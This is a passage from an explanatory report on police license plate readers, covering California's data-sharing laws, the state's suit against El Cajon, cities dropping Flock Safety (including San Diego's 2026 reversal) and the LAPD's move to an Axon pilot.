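These rulings don't yet settle the question for Los Angeles. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, avoided it in 2020 in *United States v. Yang* by ruling that the defendant had no privacy interest in the location history of a rental vehicle he had failed to return on time. In state court, the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued San Jose in November 2025 to stop it from searching data from its 500 cameras without a warrant. A judge sided with the city in a tentative ruling, treating the readers like standard surveillance cameras, according to KTVU's *Judge issues tentative ruling in San Jose ALPR suit*.

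### California's rules on sharing

California's laws don't require a warrant for a plate search. They mostly restrict who can receive the data and why.

| Rule | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SB 34, 2015 | Public agencies may share plate data only with other public agencies | How long to keep reads |
| SB 54, 2017 | Police use of staff and money for immigration enforcement, with exceptions | Sharing for other purposes |
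| Attorney General's bulletin, 2023 | Treats federal and out-of-state agencies as off limits under SB 34 | Whether courts will agree |
| Los Angeles Ordinance 188441, 2024 | Use of city resources, staff, property or data for federal immigration enforcement | Whether data a vendor controls is city data |

SB 34 also requires police to publish a privacy policy, protect the data and record who searches it and why. They must let the public comment at a meeting before starting a plate reader program. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General noted that the law doesn't create a comprehensive statewide oversight system. The LAPD's five-year retention period is therefore compatible with SB 34. In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 274, which would have limited retention of most data to 60 days, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

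SB 34 restricts who can receive license plate data, while SB 54 and the city ordinance restrict the purposes for which it can be shared. Police at a federal hospital searched data from Oxnard's cameras for criminal investigations. Under the attorney general's reading of SB 34, that was illegal even though the searches had nothing to do with immigration. An LAPD officer who looked up a plate as a favor to an ICE agent making a civil immigration arrest would probably break SB 54 and the city ordinance, even without giving the agent a login.

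The ordinance is less clear about a vendor's mistakes. In a motion, Councilmember Jurado asked the city attorney whether Flock's data sharing had violated the ordinance. If Flock opened the Westside cameras to immigration agents, the city would seem to have lent its property and data to immigration enforcement. But under the LAPD's 2023 agreement, Flock kept its rights to the data, so the city's lawyers could argue that the data wasn't the city's. Officials had promised residents that Los Angeles controlled the cameras, however, which would make that defense awkward for them.

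The inspector general wrote that the LAPD revised its plate reader policy in response to the attorney general's bulletin. But the Police Commission approved the policy in February 2023, and the bulletin didn't come out until that October, so the LAPD may have revised the policy for another reason.

### The state's case against El Cajon

The attorney general's reading of SB 34 is now before a court. On October 3, 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta asked a San Diego judge to order El Cajon to stop sharing plate data with federal and out-of-state police. His office said the city had continued "despite clear guidance and multiple warnings" (Times of San Diego, 2025). The state says the city's police department had shared data with agencies in more than two dozen states (CalMatters, 2025).

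The case depends largely on the meaning of "public agency." SB 34 defines the term to include the state, "any city, county, or city and county," and their agencies. Bonta reads this as covering only California's agencies. El Cajon could reply that a Texas city's police department is also a city agency, and that the legislature could have written "in California" if it meant to exclude other states' agencies.

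Bonta's reading fits the law's purpose better, because a privacy law would achieve little if data could leave the state freely. His argument is even stronger for federal agencies, which aren't part of any state, city or county. A judge could therefore accept El Cajon's reading and allow sharing with police in Texas, but still prohibit sharing with the Border Patrol.

The suit was still open in early 2026, and it's unclear whether the court has ruled since. A ruling in El Cajon's favor would weaken the legal basis for the statewide restrictions that Flock and many police departments now follow, but it wouldn't affect SB 54 or the Los Angeles ordinance.

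Even if the state wins completely, federal investigators could still use a warrant to demand particular records from a police department or from Flock, because state law generally can't block a valid federal warrant. Deleting plate reads sooner is the most reliable protection against that, but SB 34 doesn't require it.

### Why the city can be liable for a vendor's setting

SB 34 puts duties on whoever operates a plate reader system and on whoever uses its data. A police department can hire a company to run the servers, but it can't hand over its legal duty to protect the data. Bonta sued El Cajon, not its vendor. In 2021, activists sued the Marin County sheriff over sharing plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies, and the sheriff agreed in a settlement the following year to stop.

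A city has a better defense if it didn't know about the sharing. Suppose Flock mistakenly gives police in another state access to a Los Angeles camera, and an officer there uses a plate read to find a woman who has fled an abusive husband. She could sue under SB 34, which allows damages of at least $2,500, but only against someone who "knowingly caused the harm." The city could reply that it didn't know the other state's police had access.

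She would also have to prove that the officer received a read of her car. Mountain View couldn't prove this for the federal searches of its own cameras, so an ordinary driver might have no chance. In July 2026, a San Diego appeals court made such lawsuits harder by ruling that a company's collection of plate data isn't harm by itself (California Courts Newsroom, *appeals court finds that license plate data collection alone is not harm*, 2026).

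The defense gets much weaker once police discover the setting, because they can no longer claim ignorance if they leave it on. This may be one reason Mountain View and Oxnard shut off their cameras soon after their audits. The defense also gives departments an incentive not to check their logs, since a chief who never checks may find it easier to say that nobody knew. The state can still sue to stop the sharing without finding a driver who was harmed.

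The contract then determines whether the city can recover its costs from the vendor. The inspector general found that the Palisades loan agreement made the city and its users responsible for their acts and omissions involving the data. If Flock turned on a setting and the police failed to notice it for a year, the city and Flock could easily disagree about who should pay. The civil penalties that the LAPD sought in July 2026 would help, but the city would still be accountable to the state and to drivers.

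### Other states' laws

State limits on how long police can keep license plate data vary widely. New Hampshire requires police to delete most plate reads within three minutes, which allows alerts but effectively rules out historical searches. Minnesota allows 60 days and requires an independent audit every two years. Georgia allows 30 months but makes misuse of plate data a crime.

Virginia's 2025 law on license plate readers is one of the more detailed. It took effect that July, while the Norfolk lawsuit was under way. Police may keep the data for up to 21 days and may use the readers only for criminal investigations, missing or endangered people, and stolen or wanted vehicles. They may share data with other Virginia police but generally not with agencies elsewhere, and they must audit their systems at least every 30 days.

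Virginia's law would address several of the problems in Los Angeles. Under its 21-day limit, the LAPD would have to delete most of its five years of license plate reads. The inspector general recommended yearly audits, but the law would require monthly ones. It doesn't require a warrant, though, so it doesn't resolve the constitutional question in the Norfolk case.

Illinois restricts sharing license plate data for immigration enforcement and abortion cases. It enforced this law against Flock in 2025, but only after officials found out that federal agencies had access to the data.

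Oklahoma law may already forbid some of the ways police use plate readers. Representative Tom Gann said during a legislative study that state statutes allow the readers only for checking whether drivers have insurance, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Gann Studies License Plate Readers Impact on Privacy* (2025). This is a lawmaker's interpretation, not a court ruling. If he is right, the deputy's search in the Kyle case raised a problem under state law as well as the Constitution.

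### Congress and the federal government

In August 2025, U.S. Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Robert Garcia put pressure on Flock by opening an inquiry into how police used its network for immigration enforcement and an abortion-related search. As Democrats in the minority, they couldn't force Flock to hand over documents on their own.

That November, Krishnamoorthi and Senator Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Flock's security, because the company didn't require every customer to use multi-factor authentication. The commission doesn't have to act on such a letter. Flock made multi-factor authentication mandatory in August 2026.

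The federal government has supported police use of the cameras in a statement to the court in the Norfolk case. It has an interest in the outcome because a Fourth Amendment ruling against Norfolk would apply to federal agents in the region as well as to local police. But California's sharing law, SB 34, restricts only what California agencies give federal agents.

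## How many communities have dropped Flock, and why?

By late August 2026, 214 cities, counties and other public bodies had dropped or suspended Flock since 2021, TechSpot reported. Ninety did so in August alone. The numbers come from the *Flock Termination Tracker*, a public list kept by Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, California. The total of 214 appears to be the latest exact count that news outlets have reported, but it is now too low. In November, for example, San Diego's city council voted to shut off a network of 500 cameras.

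### Why the counts differ

When the LAPD's agreement lapsed in July, news reports gave much smaller totals. *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) cited the ACLU as saying that more than 55 localities had ended contracts in the past year. Other reports said over 80 communities had canceled, rejected or deactivated the cameras.

The "over 80" figure probably came from DeFlock, the volunteer project that maps plate readers. Breached.Company (2026) cites DeFlock's count of more than 90 jurisdictions that had "cancelled, declined to renew, rejected, or deactivated" Flock cameras since January 2025. That wording is nearly the same as the wording used with the "over 80" figure, and a running count that passed 90 in the summer would have been in the 80s shortly before. Nothing published confirms this inference.

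| Who counted | Total | Period | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU | More than 55 | The year to July 2026 | Ended contracts |
| DeFlock | More than 90 | January 2025 to summer 2026 | Cancellations, nonrenewals, rejected proposals and deactivated cameras |
| Secure Justice | 214 | 2021 to late August 2026 | Terminations, suspensions and nonrenewals |

Much of the gap is due to timing. Without August, Secure Justice's total would have been 124, and only 75 of those were from 2026. But 75 in seven months is still more than the ACLU had counted in a year, so the definitions must matter too, or the ACLU's list was less complete. Secure Justice includes suspensions, and it lists sheriffs and institutions as well as cities and counties.

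DeFlock's definition is also broader because it would count a town that votes down its first Flock contract and so has no cameras to remove. Secure Justice's published categories leave out such towns.

The Institute for Justice (2026) started a fourth list in August. It covers contracts that local governments have canceled or not renewed with any plate reader company since the start of 2025. A city that dropped Motorola would belong on that list but not the other three.

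Each of these totals can include places that still use plate readers. Los Angeles fits Secure Justice's definition because its agreement lapsed, but the LAPD kept most of its readers and was still negotiating with Flock in September. Richmond, California, would also qualify because it suspended its cameras in 2025, even though its council later turned them back on. Some of the cities that canceled are switching to Flock's competitors, Diaz (2026) reports in *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*.

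Each community also counts once in the totals, whether it had two Flock cameras, like St. Paul, Minnesota, or 500, like San Diego. A count of lost cameras would better measure how much the network has shrunk, but the trackers' published totals don't include one.

### How quickly the number rose

Secure Justice's figures imply that 49 communities dropped Flock from 2021 through 2025, 75 in the first seven months of 2026, and 90 in August. August's number was four times July's, so about 22 dropped it in July and an average of about nine a month did from January through June.

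Chemello (2026) claimed in *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts* that the pace had increased tenfold within a couple of months. About ten times as many communities dropped Flock in August as in a typical month in the first half of the year, which helps explain the claim. But Chemello was writing in October, and the published figures don't show whether the August pace continued into the autumn.

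The dates are also approximate. Secure Justice uses the date of a vote, an announcement or a news report, not the date the cameras were turned off. If volunteers searched harder for cancellations once the subject was in the news, some of the August entries may reflect earlier decisions. That could explain part of the jump, but probably not most of it. The Washington Post published its investigation of officers who misused Flock at the start of August, and the governors of Florida and Texas both turned against the cameras at the end of the month.

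### Flock's ten-to-one claim

Flock says it is still growing. Courtney Terlecki, a company spokesperson, said in August that new city partnerships had outpaced nonrenewals by about 10 to one so far in 2026. The company didn't disclose how many new customers it had added, so nobody outside Flock can check the ratio.

If "nonrenewals" in Flock's claim meant all 165 departures that Secure Justice had counted in 2026, Flock would have signed about 1,650 new cities in eight months, or about a third as many as all the communities it says it serves. Flock was more likely counting something narrower. Strictly speaking, a nonrenewal is a contract that runs out, so the word could exclude cities that canceled early and cities that switched their cameras off but are still under contract. If only 40 of the 165 were nonrenewals in that sense, 400 new cities would be enough to make the claim true.

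Flock also didn't define "partnership". The word could cover a free loan of cameras, like the one the LAPD got after the Palisades fire, or a town's lease of two cameras. The number of partnerships can therefore rise while the number of cameras falls, for example if a company gains ten small towns and loses one big city.

A ratio for the whole year also doesn't reflect what happened in August. Even if Flock did sign 1,650 cities, that would average about 206 a month, against 90 departures in August, or a ratio closer to two to one for that month.

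Flock's totals don't help much either, because they are too imprecise to show whether the number of communities using its products is rising. In late August, Flock said that number was more than 5,000. Earlier that month, according to a campaign page by Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian student group, Flock had told the Washington Post that it had more than 120,000 cameras in more than 6,000 communities. Both statements can be true, since each gives only a minimum.

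Still, Flock is right about the overall scale. The 165 departures amount to about 3 percent of its customers, and the network remained largely intact at the end of August.

### The reasons communities give

The Secure Justice list records each agency, the date and the type of action, but not the reasons, so it can't show which reason is most common. Most councils mention several at once. TechSpot describes cities from Lansing, Michigan, to Pflugerville, Texas, and lists cost, data sharing, the reach of the network and misuse by officers as concerns, but doesn't match them to particular cities.

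Fear of federal access is a common reason, as in Evanston, Mountain View and Santa Cruz, California. The Santa Cruz council voted 6–1 to end its contract, and KQED's *As Federal Surveillance Grows, Santa Cruz Axes Powerful License Plate Readers* connects the vote to worries about the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. The local news site Lookout lists the reasons as "data breaches", pushback from residents and a recommendation from three councilmembers. In this debate, "breach" often means that an outside agency searched data it shouldn't have been able to reach, not that hackers broke in.

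Misuse by officers has pushed other governments to act. On August 17, Atlanta's mayor, Andre Dickens, ordered a 30-day review of how the city used Flock. Several cases of police misusing the system had just come to light in the area, including some involving eight officers in DeKalb County, which covers part of Atlanta. A review is much milder than a cancellation, but this one is notable because Atlanta is Flock's home city and its metropolitan area reportedly has about 5,000 plate readers.

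Cost is harder to separate from other reasons, because a city that stops trusting the cameras also stops wanting to pay for them. San Diego's mayor, Todd Gloria, combined the two arguments when he said that "every city investment has to justify itself." Leaving can also cost money. In July, the commissioners of Monroe County, Indiana, canceled their contract more than a year early and agreed to spend $3,000 to remove six cameras.

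Some officials object to Flock more than to plate readers in general. Mountain View's police chief said he had lost confidence in the company, and the LAPD wanted a contract that gave it control of the data. This objection is the easiest for Flock to answer with better contract terms, and the easiest for competitors to exploit.

Local politics often determines when a community drops Flock. On August 26, the St. Paul City Council unanimously asked the city and Ramsey County to end their Flock contracts. The mayor and the police chief announced the same day that the city would remove its two cameras, according to MPR News' *St. Paul mayor, police chief announce removal of Flock cameras* (2026). They called this an interim step and asked state lawmakers for a standard that would balance privacy and public safety. Agreeing with the council was probably easier than opposing it because the city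 had only two cameras.

### Opposition from both parties

The two most prominent state officials to act against the cameras are Republicans. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida as saying that a drive to a roadside store is "really none of the government's damn business". A few days later, on August 31, the state's transportation department barred all companies' plate readers from state highways. Several Florida sheriffs then ended their Flock contracts, and many of them gave up the cameras on local roads too.

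On August 28, Texas Governor Greg Abbott blocked state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. His press secretary cited the Lufkin officer facing 100 felony counts over his searches. Abbott may also have acted because the Texas Tribune was about to report that a state agency had secretly used $30 million from a tax on car insurance to pay for a large network of the cameras. After his order, El Paso and several smaller cities and counties ended their contracts.

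The Florida rule covers only state highways, and the Texas order covers only state agencies' money. Neither stops a city from putting Flock cameras on its own streets with its own money.

Opposition to Flock also crosses party lines at the local level. In Hood County, Texas, commissioners had a constable unplug and cover three of the cameras. The conservative website *Townhall* covered the cancellations as a privacy and surveillance issue in *Cities Are Giving Up on Flock Safety Cameras* (Charles, 2026). The groups tracking Flock's problems include the ACLU, usually associated with the left, and the libertarian Institute for Justice.

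Opponents of the cameras have different concerns. DeSantis warned about a "digital AI surveillance state" in general, while many Democrats worry about what federal agents under a Republican president will do with the data. Both groups can agree to remove a camera, but they may find it harder to agree on a law about who can access the remaining ones.

Support for the cameras also crosses party lines. Two Democratic mayors, Karen Bass of Los Angeles and Todd Gloria of San Diego, defended plate readers in 2026, and the Trump administration has backed Norfolk's cameras in court.

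### San Diego's reversal

San Diego kept its Flock readers after a long public fight in December 2025, voted to continue the contract the following June, and then voted 7–0 in November to stop using them.

San Diego had already been through a similar fight. A decade ago it agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors meant to collect data on traffic and parking. More than a year passed before police realized that about 3,000 of the lights had cameras. They began using the footage in 2018, residents objected, and the whole system was shut down in 2020. This history comes from a San Diego Union-Tribune article that the Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans (PANA) reposted as *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). PANA works with immigrants and refugees and belongs to the coalition that opposed both systems.

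The second system was smaller but could do more. In 2023, the council approved a five-year agreement with the company Ubicquia for 500 streetlight cameras paired with Flock's plate-reading technology, according to the City of San Diego's *Crime-Solving Cameras First to Receive Authorization Under Surveillance Ordinance* (2023). Each year, the city's surveillance ordinance lets the council renew, change or withdraw its permission for each surveillance technology the police use.

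In a November 2025 memo, before the 2025 review, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board urged the city council to stop using the readers until the police had corrected their annual report on them (*PAB Review and Recommendation*, 2025). The board also told the council that neither Flock nor the police were complying with the ordinance.

On December 9, 2025, after nearly six hours of comment and debate, the San Diego City Council approved 54 policies for police surveillance technology, 52 of them unanimously. KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025) reported that the plate reader policy passed 5–3 and the streetlight camera policy 6–2. KPBS says the ninth member, Jennifer Campbell, was absent, while Times of San Diego's *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition* (2025) says she abstained on the plate readers. Police argued that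 the readers helped an understaffed department solve crimes, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025).

Even then, the council wasn't comfortable with Flock. The next day, Council President Joe LaCava and Councilmember Kent Lee sent the mayor and the police chief a memo urging the department to consider other vendors, according to Axios' *San Diego leaders push police to seek alternatives to Flock for surveillance* (2025). That same month, the police signed a contract for Flock's Nova platform without taking it through the public review, from which they said it was exempt. The deal became public only in April 2026, through Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and probably weakened the department's argument that public oversight was working.

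The local ACLU foundation sued San Diego and its police department over the cameras in September. According to *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* (McWhinney, 2026), opponents gained a majority on the nine-member council on October 13, when council member Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for Flock, called for the cameras to be removed. Whitburn said many people worried that immigration agents were using the cameras, which describes a fear rather than a documented search of the city's data.

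Eight days later, a council committee voted to end the city's use of Flock. The full council still had to agree, and Mayor Gloria could have vetoed the decision (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*). Gloria still firmly supported the cameras, and said that month that limiting them would amount to "making life easier for criminals."

On November 12, news broke that police investigating one of their own officers had used the readers to track him and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. Two more supporters, Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert, withdrew their backing, which gave opponents enough votes to override a veto. LaCava moved the yearly review up from December to the following Monday, and Gloria promised not to veto the result.

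The police department didn't accept that it had done anything wrong. According to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), it said its internal affairs unit had used the readers in six investigations of specific misconduct allegations, and that its policy didn't limit them to criminal cases. If that is correct, the search was permitted, and there would have been no reason for a tool that looks for rogue officers to flag it. Councilmembers were objecting to what the rules allowed. Campillo, who had called the readers a proven tool against serious crime, said the case called "the entire program into question."

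On November 16, the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to withdraw its authorization for the plate readers. KPBS's account, which PANA reposted as *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), calls this a "stunning turnaround" from the June vote. The council also voted 5–2 to rescind its permission for the streetlight cameras, so two members who wanted to end the plate readers were willing to keep the video. Dozens of other police technologies remained authorized.

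Opponents already had a majority on the council in October. The misuse story then made that majority large enough to override a veto and brought the vote forward by a few weeks. Without the story, the mayor might have been able to save the program.

*City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (KPBS, 2026) reports that the vote ended police access but left the cameras in place at first. By noon the next day, every officer had lost access except two administrators who were winding the system down. That Friday, Flock confirmed that it had disconnected its services. The city is working with Flock to erase the data, except what police had already saved as evidence. Ubicquia will remove the cameras at no charge. The deadline is February 1, according to *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* (Ludy, 2026).

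The Union-Tribune wrote that San Diego appeared to be the largest US city to shut off its network of mounted plate readers. Los Angeles is bigger, but the LAPD lost only its Flock cameras and still has 160 Motorola readers on poles.

### Communities that stayed

Most of Flock's customers have kept their cameras, some only after a serious debate. The best-documented such case is San Jose, California, which has about as many cameras as San Diego had.

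In March 2026, the San Jose City Council voted unanimously to keep its Flock cameras under tighter rules that Police Chief Paul Joseph had proposed. The council was responding to the same privacy concerns that had led other Bay Area cities to drop Flock, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026). Joseph's proposal may have helped the program survive. It gave the council a way to respond to residents without giving up the cameras, and no local scandal was pressuring the council to go further.

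The council was less satisfied with Flock than its unanimous vote suggested. At the urging of Councilmember Peter Ortiz, it also told city staff to "explore alternative vendors". Ortiz said he had no problem with plate readers and wanted to end the Flock contract that day, but didn't think he had the votes, San José Spotlight reported. Some residents questioned whether Mayor Matt Mahan should have voted, because several major donors to his campaign for governor had invested in Flock.

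## What did cities do after leaving Flock?

Los Angeles, Denver and Fresno turned to Axon. Tempe, Arizona, switched off its cameras and chose no replacement. Berkeley, California, kept Flock for another year and invited other companies to bid. A city that changes vendors can write a better contract, but it still has to decide how long to keep the data, who can search it and who checks the searches.

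### Axon's trial in the San Fernando Valley

On September 22, the Los Angeles Police Commission approved a three-month trial of Axon plate readers on streetlights, ten weeks after it suspended new cameras and contracts. Axon would provide 30 cameras at no cost, according to MyNewsLA's *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026). A subcontractor, Ubicquia, would clamp them to the tops of the lights and power them from the lights' wiring. All 30 were meant for Council District 3, which includes Encino, Tarzana and Woodland Hills.

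The trial doesn't replace what the LAPD lost in July, because it has about a fifth as many cameras as Flock had and none on the Westside, where Flock's were. *LAPD's ALPR Pilot Program Put On Hold by City Council* (Jany, 2026) described an agreement that would allow hundreds of cameras. That probably refers to a later expansion, since reports from the committee hearing two weeks later give the number as 30.

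Ubicquia also supplied the 500 streetlight cameras that San Diego paired with Flock's software and voted in November to stop using. The company advertises AI that can identify vehicles, plates, pedestrians and other objects, according to MyNewsLA's *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026). Dean Gialamas, the LAPD's chief information officer, told the council that the department's readers don't use face recognition, record audio or analyze people. Both statements can be true, because software can detect a pedestrian without identifying anyone, and the LAPD may not be getting every feature Ubicquia sells.

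In September the commission also voted 3–0 for a separate ten-year, $235 million contract with Axon. The contract appears to cover plate readers, body cameras, in-car video and report-writing software, and it still had to go to the City Council, according to *LAPD ALPR Pilot Approved as Axon Tech Deal Heads to City Council* (2026). It's unclear whether the council has voted on it.

The trial followed the inspector general's advice that even free agreements should require the commission's approval. He had also wanted the city to reassess its vendors first, but it's unclear whether the city had finished doing so when the commission approved the trial.

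### One vote short of a veto

On October 6, the City Council voted 10–4 to review the commission's decision. Councilmember Hugo Soto-Martinez and Council President Marqueece Harris-Dawson had sponsored the motion. Two weeks later, the council's Public Safety Committee voted 3–2 to recommend a veto.

The full council voted 9–6 for the veto on October 27, but a veto needs two-thirds of the 15 members, or ten votes, so the commission's approval stood. *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program* (Rainey, 2026) reported the same count. The title of MyNewsLA's *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026) is slightly misleading, because most of the council voted to block the trial. Harris-Dawson, who had sponsored the review three weeks earlier, was one of the six who opposed the veto, which would have passed with his vote.

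A veto would have sent the trial back to the commission without affecting the readers the LAPD already had. Soto-Martinez wanted three things before any cameras went up:

- an independent audit of how the LAPD and outside agencies had used plate data in the past
- oversight by the commission of any sharing outside the department
- stricter limits on how many LAPD employees could use the system.

John Lee, who chairs the committee and supported the trial, also asked for an audit, but of the trial's results. It would cover privacy, security, retention and access, and list everyone with direct or indirect access to the data. He asked the commission to review the findings before it expanded the trial or made it permanent.

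Lee's audit could show whether Axon's new system works as promised, but not whether outside agencies had searched the LAPD's cameras during the Flock years. The department's own check for the words "ICE" and "immigration" didn't settle that either. Only Soto-Martinez's audit would look for those searches, and the city could still order it even if the trial continues.

Bob Blumenfield, who represents District 3, said he would gladly support a separate review of the policy but didn't want to slow down a trial that had been "in the works for a very long time". If the cameras went up right after the vote, the three-month trial will end in late January 2027.

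### The LAPD's new rules

The department wrote new rules for its plate readers to go with the trial, and Chief Jim McDonnell sent all staff a notice about them on October 16. Gialamas told the committee the LAPD was already putting many of the safeguards in place. A week later, Councilmember Eunisses Hernandez said the promised oversight didn't exist. She was probably overstating it, but the rules were too new for anyone outside the department to have seen them work.

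Under the changes listed in MyNewsLA's *LA Streetlight Camera Pilot Faces Scrutiny Over Invasion of Privacy* (2026), officers will need a supervisor's approval, online training and a passing test score before they can use the system. Only certain officers will have access to the data, and the period they can search will be shorter. The rules also ban unauthorized sharing and unauthorized "secondary use", meaning use of the data for something other than its original purpose.

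The limit on sharing looks less strict than it sounds. The new policy restricts sharing to certain agencies. MyNewsLA names 13 of them, including the Torrance police and the Madera County sheriff, and says there are others. The LAPD already had agreements with 15 agencies, and at least six of those are on the new list. The department may have written its existing partners into the policy.

In September 2025, Los Angeles County's supervisors asked the Sheriff's Department to restrict how it shared and stored license plate data. They cited CalMatters' reporting that roughly a dozen police and sheriff's departments in Southern California had shared such data with federal immigration agencies.

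Commander Randy Goddard told the committee about another rule: an alert isn't probable cause, and an officer "must verify the plate" and confirm the car's status through an independent source before acting. This is stricter than the earlier policy, which only required officers to try to verify a record. How much it helps depends on what counts as independent. Checking the same state database that produced the alert wouldn't catch an out-of-date entry, but calling the agency that made the entry, as Roseville does, could.

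### Where that leaves Flock

The LAPD was still negotiating with Flock in July, according to LAist, and was still doing so in September. But in October, MyNewsLA listed only Axon and Motorola as the department's suppliers. The LAPD and Flock don't appear to have announced a new agreement by early December.

Gialamas told the council that the Axon contract would be the template for all future plate reader vendors. If the department follows through, Flock would have to accept similar terms to return. A successful trial would also make it easier for the LAPD to insist on those terms, because it could use another company's cameras instead. In July, it had no replacement for the 138 cameras it lost by refusing Flock's terms.

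### Denver and Fresno switch to Axon

Denver's contract with Flock ended on March 31, 2026. The City Council then voted 7–6 to replace Flock with 50 Axon cameras for one year, at a cost of $150,000.

The Denver mayor's policy director, Tim Hoffman, asked a city council committee to postpone its vote on the Axon contract for a week because the contract wasn't ready, according to the Denver Gazette's *Denver mayor’s office requests delay on Axon ALPR contract vote*. The administration had promised council members that they could review it first. Without it, they could have compared the reputations of Axon and Flock, but not what each company had agreed to do with the data.

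The one-year term is a safeguard because the council can let the contract expire, as Los Angeles did with Flock, if Axon's system leaks data or the police misuse it. A ten-year contract like the one proposed in Los Angeles makes that harder, especially if it bundles plate readers with the body cameras and evidence storage that officers use every day. The council could reduce the risk by insisting on the right to cancel the plate readers separately.

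Denver's price comes to $3,000 per camera per year. At that rate, three months' use of the 30 cameras in Los Angeles would be worth about $22,500, not counting installation. That is a small expense for a company seeking $235 million from the same department. A free trial is also a sales pitch, though that doesn't mean there is anything wrong with this one. Flock's loan of cameras to the LAPD was meant to last six months and lasted about 18.

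Fresno, California, also switched from Flock to Axon in December. *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents* (Morano, 2026) reported that the city council approved the Axon deal over residents' objections to the technology. Changing companies does not resolve objections to plate readers themselves.

### Tempe and Berkeley take other paths

Tempe tried Axon's readers, then switched off its 33 Flock cameras without choosing a replacement. Distrust of Flock wasn't enough to make Tempe switch to a competitor. It's unclear from the decision alone whether the problem was price, performance or privacy. Tempe can still buy readers later, and its residents may still pass other cities' cameras because Tempe is in the middle of the Phoenix metropolitan area.

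Berkeley extended its Flock contract for a year, refused to expand it and opened competitive bidding. The police keep their cameras in the meantime, which avoids a gap like the one Denver had in April. But Berkeley's data stays with Flock for another year, with whatever risks made the city look elsewhere.

A big advantage of bidding is that the city can set its requirements before it picks a company. These could include deletion after 30 days, no network lookup and a fixed payment for each improper disclosure. Each bidder then has to accept or refuse them while it still wants the sale. Los Angeles tried to get such terms from Flock after using its cameras for three years, when the company had less reason to agree. But bidding helps only if the requirements are specific, because every company will promise "strong privacy protections" if that is all Berkeley asks for.

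### Does a new company solve the problem?

Some of the risks come from how a company builds and runs its system, and others come from the contract or the police department's own decisions. The table separates them.

| Issue | What the company controls | What the contract can require | What the city decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | The default period | Deletion on schedule, with proof | How long to keep reads |
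| Ownership | Its standard terms | City ownership and limits on the company's use | Whether to sign |
| Network lookup | Whether the feature exists and how it turns on | No changes without written permission | Which agencies can search |
| Audits | What the log records | The city's right to inspect the company | Who checks the log, and how often |
| Penalties | Very little | Payment for improper sharing | Discipline for its own staff |

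Cities mostly decide how long to keep license plate data. The LAPD kept it for five years with Flock, Motorola and Axon, so switching between them wouldn't get data deleted sooner. Gialamas said the department had updated its retention rules, but it's unclear how long it will now keep data. The shorter search period for officers is a separate change that limits casual searches but doesn't delete old records.

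Changing companies improves the LAPD's position on data ownership. Its 2022 contract with Axon already made the department the sole owner of its data, while the main Flock agreement let Flock use the data for any purpose. But ownership doesn't keep the company from looking at the data. Axon's *Detailed Explanation of Use Case* describes accessing plate records in a customer's database to find and fix reading errors, which could reduce false alerts. This access is close to what the LAPD wanted to stop Flock from doing without written permission, so the Los Angeles contract should specify whether Axon needs permission too.

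Of everything in the table, network lookup depends most on the company. Mountain View's police said Flock had turned on the nationwide setting without permission, and a city can't prevent that with a better policy. A company that doesn't offer such a setting, or that lets only the customer change it, removes the risk. Axon's network of fixed readers is also probably much smaller than Flock's, since Axon introduced its own models only in 2025, so any single mistake is less serious for now. But as more cities follow Denver and Fresno, police will want to search each other's Axon cameras for the same reasons they wanted to search Flock's.

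Audits depend on what the company chooses to log and on whether someone at the police department reads the log. Flock, for example, removed plates and officers' names from its log of outside searches. Jany reported that the proposed Axon contract provides for regular audits, and the LAPD's new policy changes how often the department conducts them. The department had published only one audit of its license plate readers by July, so keeping to almost any schedule would be an improvement.

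Penalties have to be written into the contract. The LAPD wanted Flock to pay if data reached agencies that don't follow state and local law, and it's unclear whether Axon has agreed to the same penalty. If it hasn't, the department has dropped one of the demands that led it to let the Flock agreement lapse. Even a large penalty would apply only to the company's own failures, and only to those an audit found.

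Changing vendors might have prevented some of the failures of the past two years, but not others. A different vendor might well have prevented the nationwide searches in Mountain View and the "configuration error" in Ventura County, because police in both places blamed Flock's settings. It wouldn't have helped in Dayton, where the police opened access to the data themselves, or in San Francisco, where an authorized user ran searches for federal agencies. It also wouldn't have stopped officers from using valid logins to track their former partners. Other vendors' systems have had problems too. Forest Park, Illinois, shared data with Customs and Border Protection through Motorola's system, and the 161 Los Angeles alerts for cars that weren't stolen came from Axon's cameras.

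A city that no longer trusts Flock's settings therefore has a good reason to switch. If the city's own officers caused the problem, changing its rules matters more than replacing its cameras.

City policy also has limits. In February 2023, the Los Angeles Board of Police Commissioners approved a revised policy that already covered access, training, sharing, retention, deletion and security. Within months, the department signed a Flock agreement that undercut the policy, and it didn't check searches closely enough to know whether officers followed the policy. The October rules are more detailed, but they could fail in the same way if nobody outside the technology bureau enforces them.

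### The argument for having no readers

Some opponents object to license plate cameras from any company, even on better terms. They argue that police can't misuse, leak or hand over a record they never made. Safeguards on stored records can fail, because contracts expire, a new police chief can change a policy, and a court can order a department to give up data it promised to protect.

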